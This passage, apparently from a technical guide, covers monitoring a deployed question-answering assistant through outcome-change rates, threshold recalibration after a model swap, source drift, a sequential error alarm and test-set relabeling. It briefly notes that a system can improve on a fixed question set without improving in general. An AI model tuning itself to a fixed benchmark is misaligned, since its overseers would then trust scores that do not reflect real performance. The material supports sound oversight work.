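where g is the type of outcome for question x, such as an answer, an abstention or a referral to a person. If 12 of 200 questions change from one outcome to another, D is 6 percent, and staff should read those 12 replies. The measure misses a change from a right answer to a wrong one, so the team has to check correctness too. *RADE* recommends adding fresh questions at each update, since a system can improve on the fixed set without improving in general.

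A new model also needs a new threshold. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) studied a system that returns a set of possible answers and should leave out the right one at most 10 percent of the time. When they switched to a smaller model but kept a threshold based on the old model's scores, the system left out the right answer 16.4 percent of the time. Recalibrating the threshold reduced this to 9.9 percent.

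Changes to the source may do less damage. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) repeated 2,000 web searches about three months after setting its thresholds. Fewer than half of the top three pages were the same, but the thresholds still worked because the evidence was about as good as before. The test does not cover a company that launches a new product or rewrites its rules.

Frequent checks create a statistical problem. If a weekly test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it has about a 93 percent chance of at least one in a year. Dubey and Huo describe an alarm that staff can check as often as they like. Applied to wrong answers, it keeps a running score E, which starts at 1 and changes after each reviewed answer:

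E_new = E_old × (1 + λ(M − b))

M is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, b is the highest error rate the company accepts, and λ sets how strongly each answer changes E. Staff must fix λ before they see the answer. With b = 0.10 and λ = 2, a wrong answer multiplies E by 2.8 and a right one multiplies it by 0.8. As long as the true error rate is 10 percent or less, E does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. If the error rate is 30 percent from the start, E typically reaches 20 after about 20 reviewed answers.

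In tests on multiple-choice questions, the alarm detected all 210 harmful simulated changes and gave no false alarms in 222 harmless runs. Its main drawback is that someone has to establish the right answer to each question it counts.

The test set also needs updating when the sources change. Once the head of underwriting adds a flood renewal rule to the manual, the right response to "May we renew our flood policies?" changes from an abstention to an answer. If nobody updates the label, the assistant will lose points for using the new rule.
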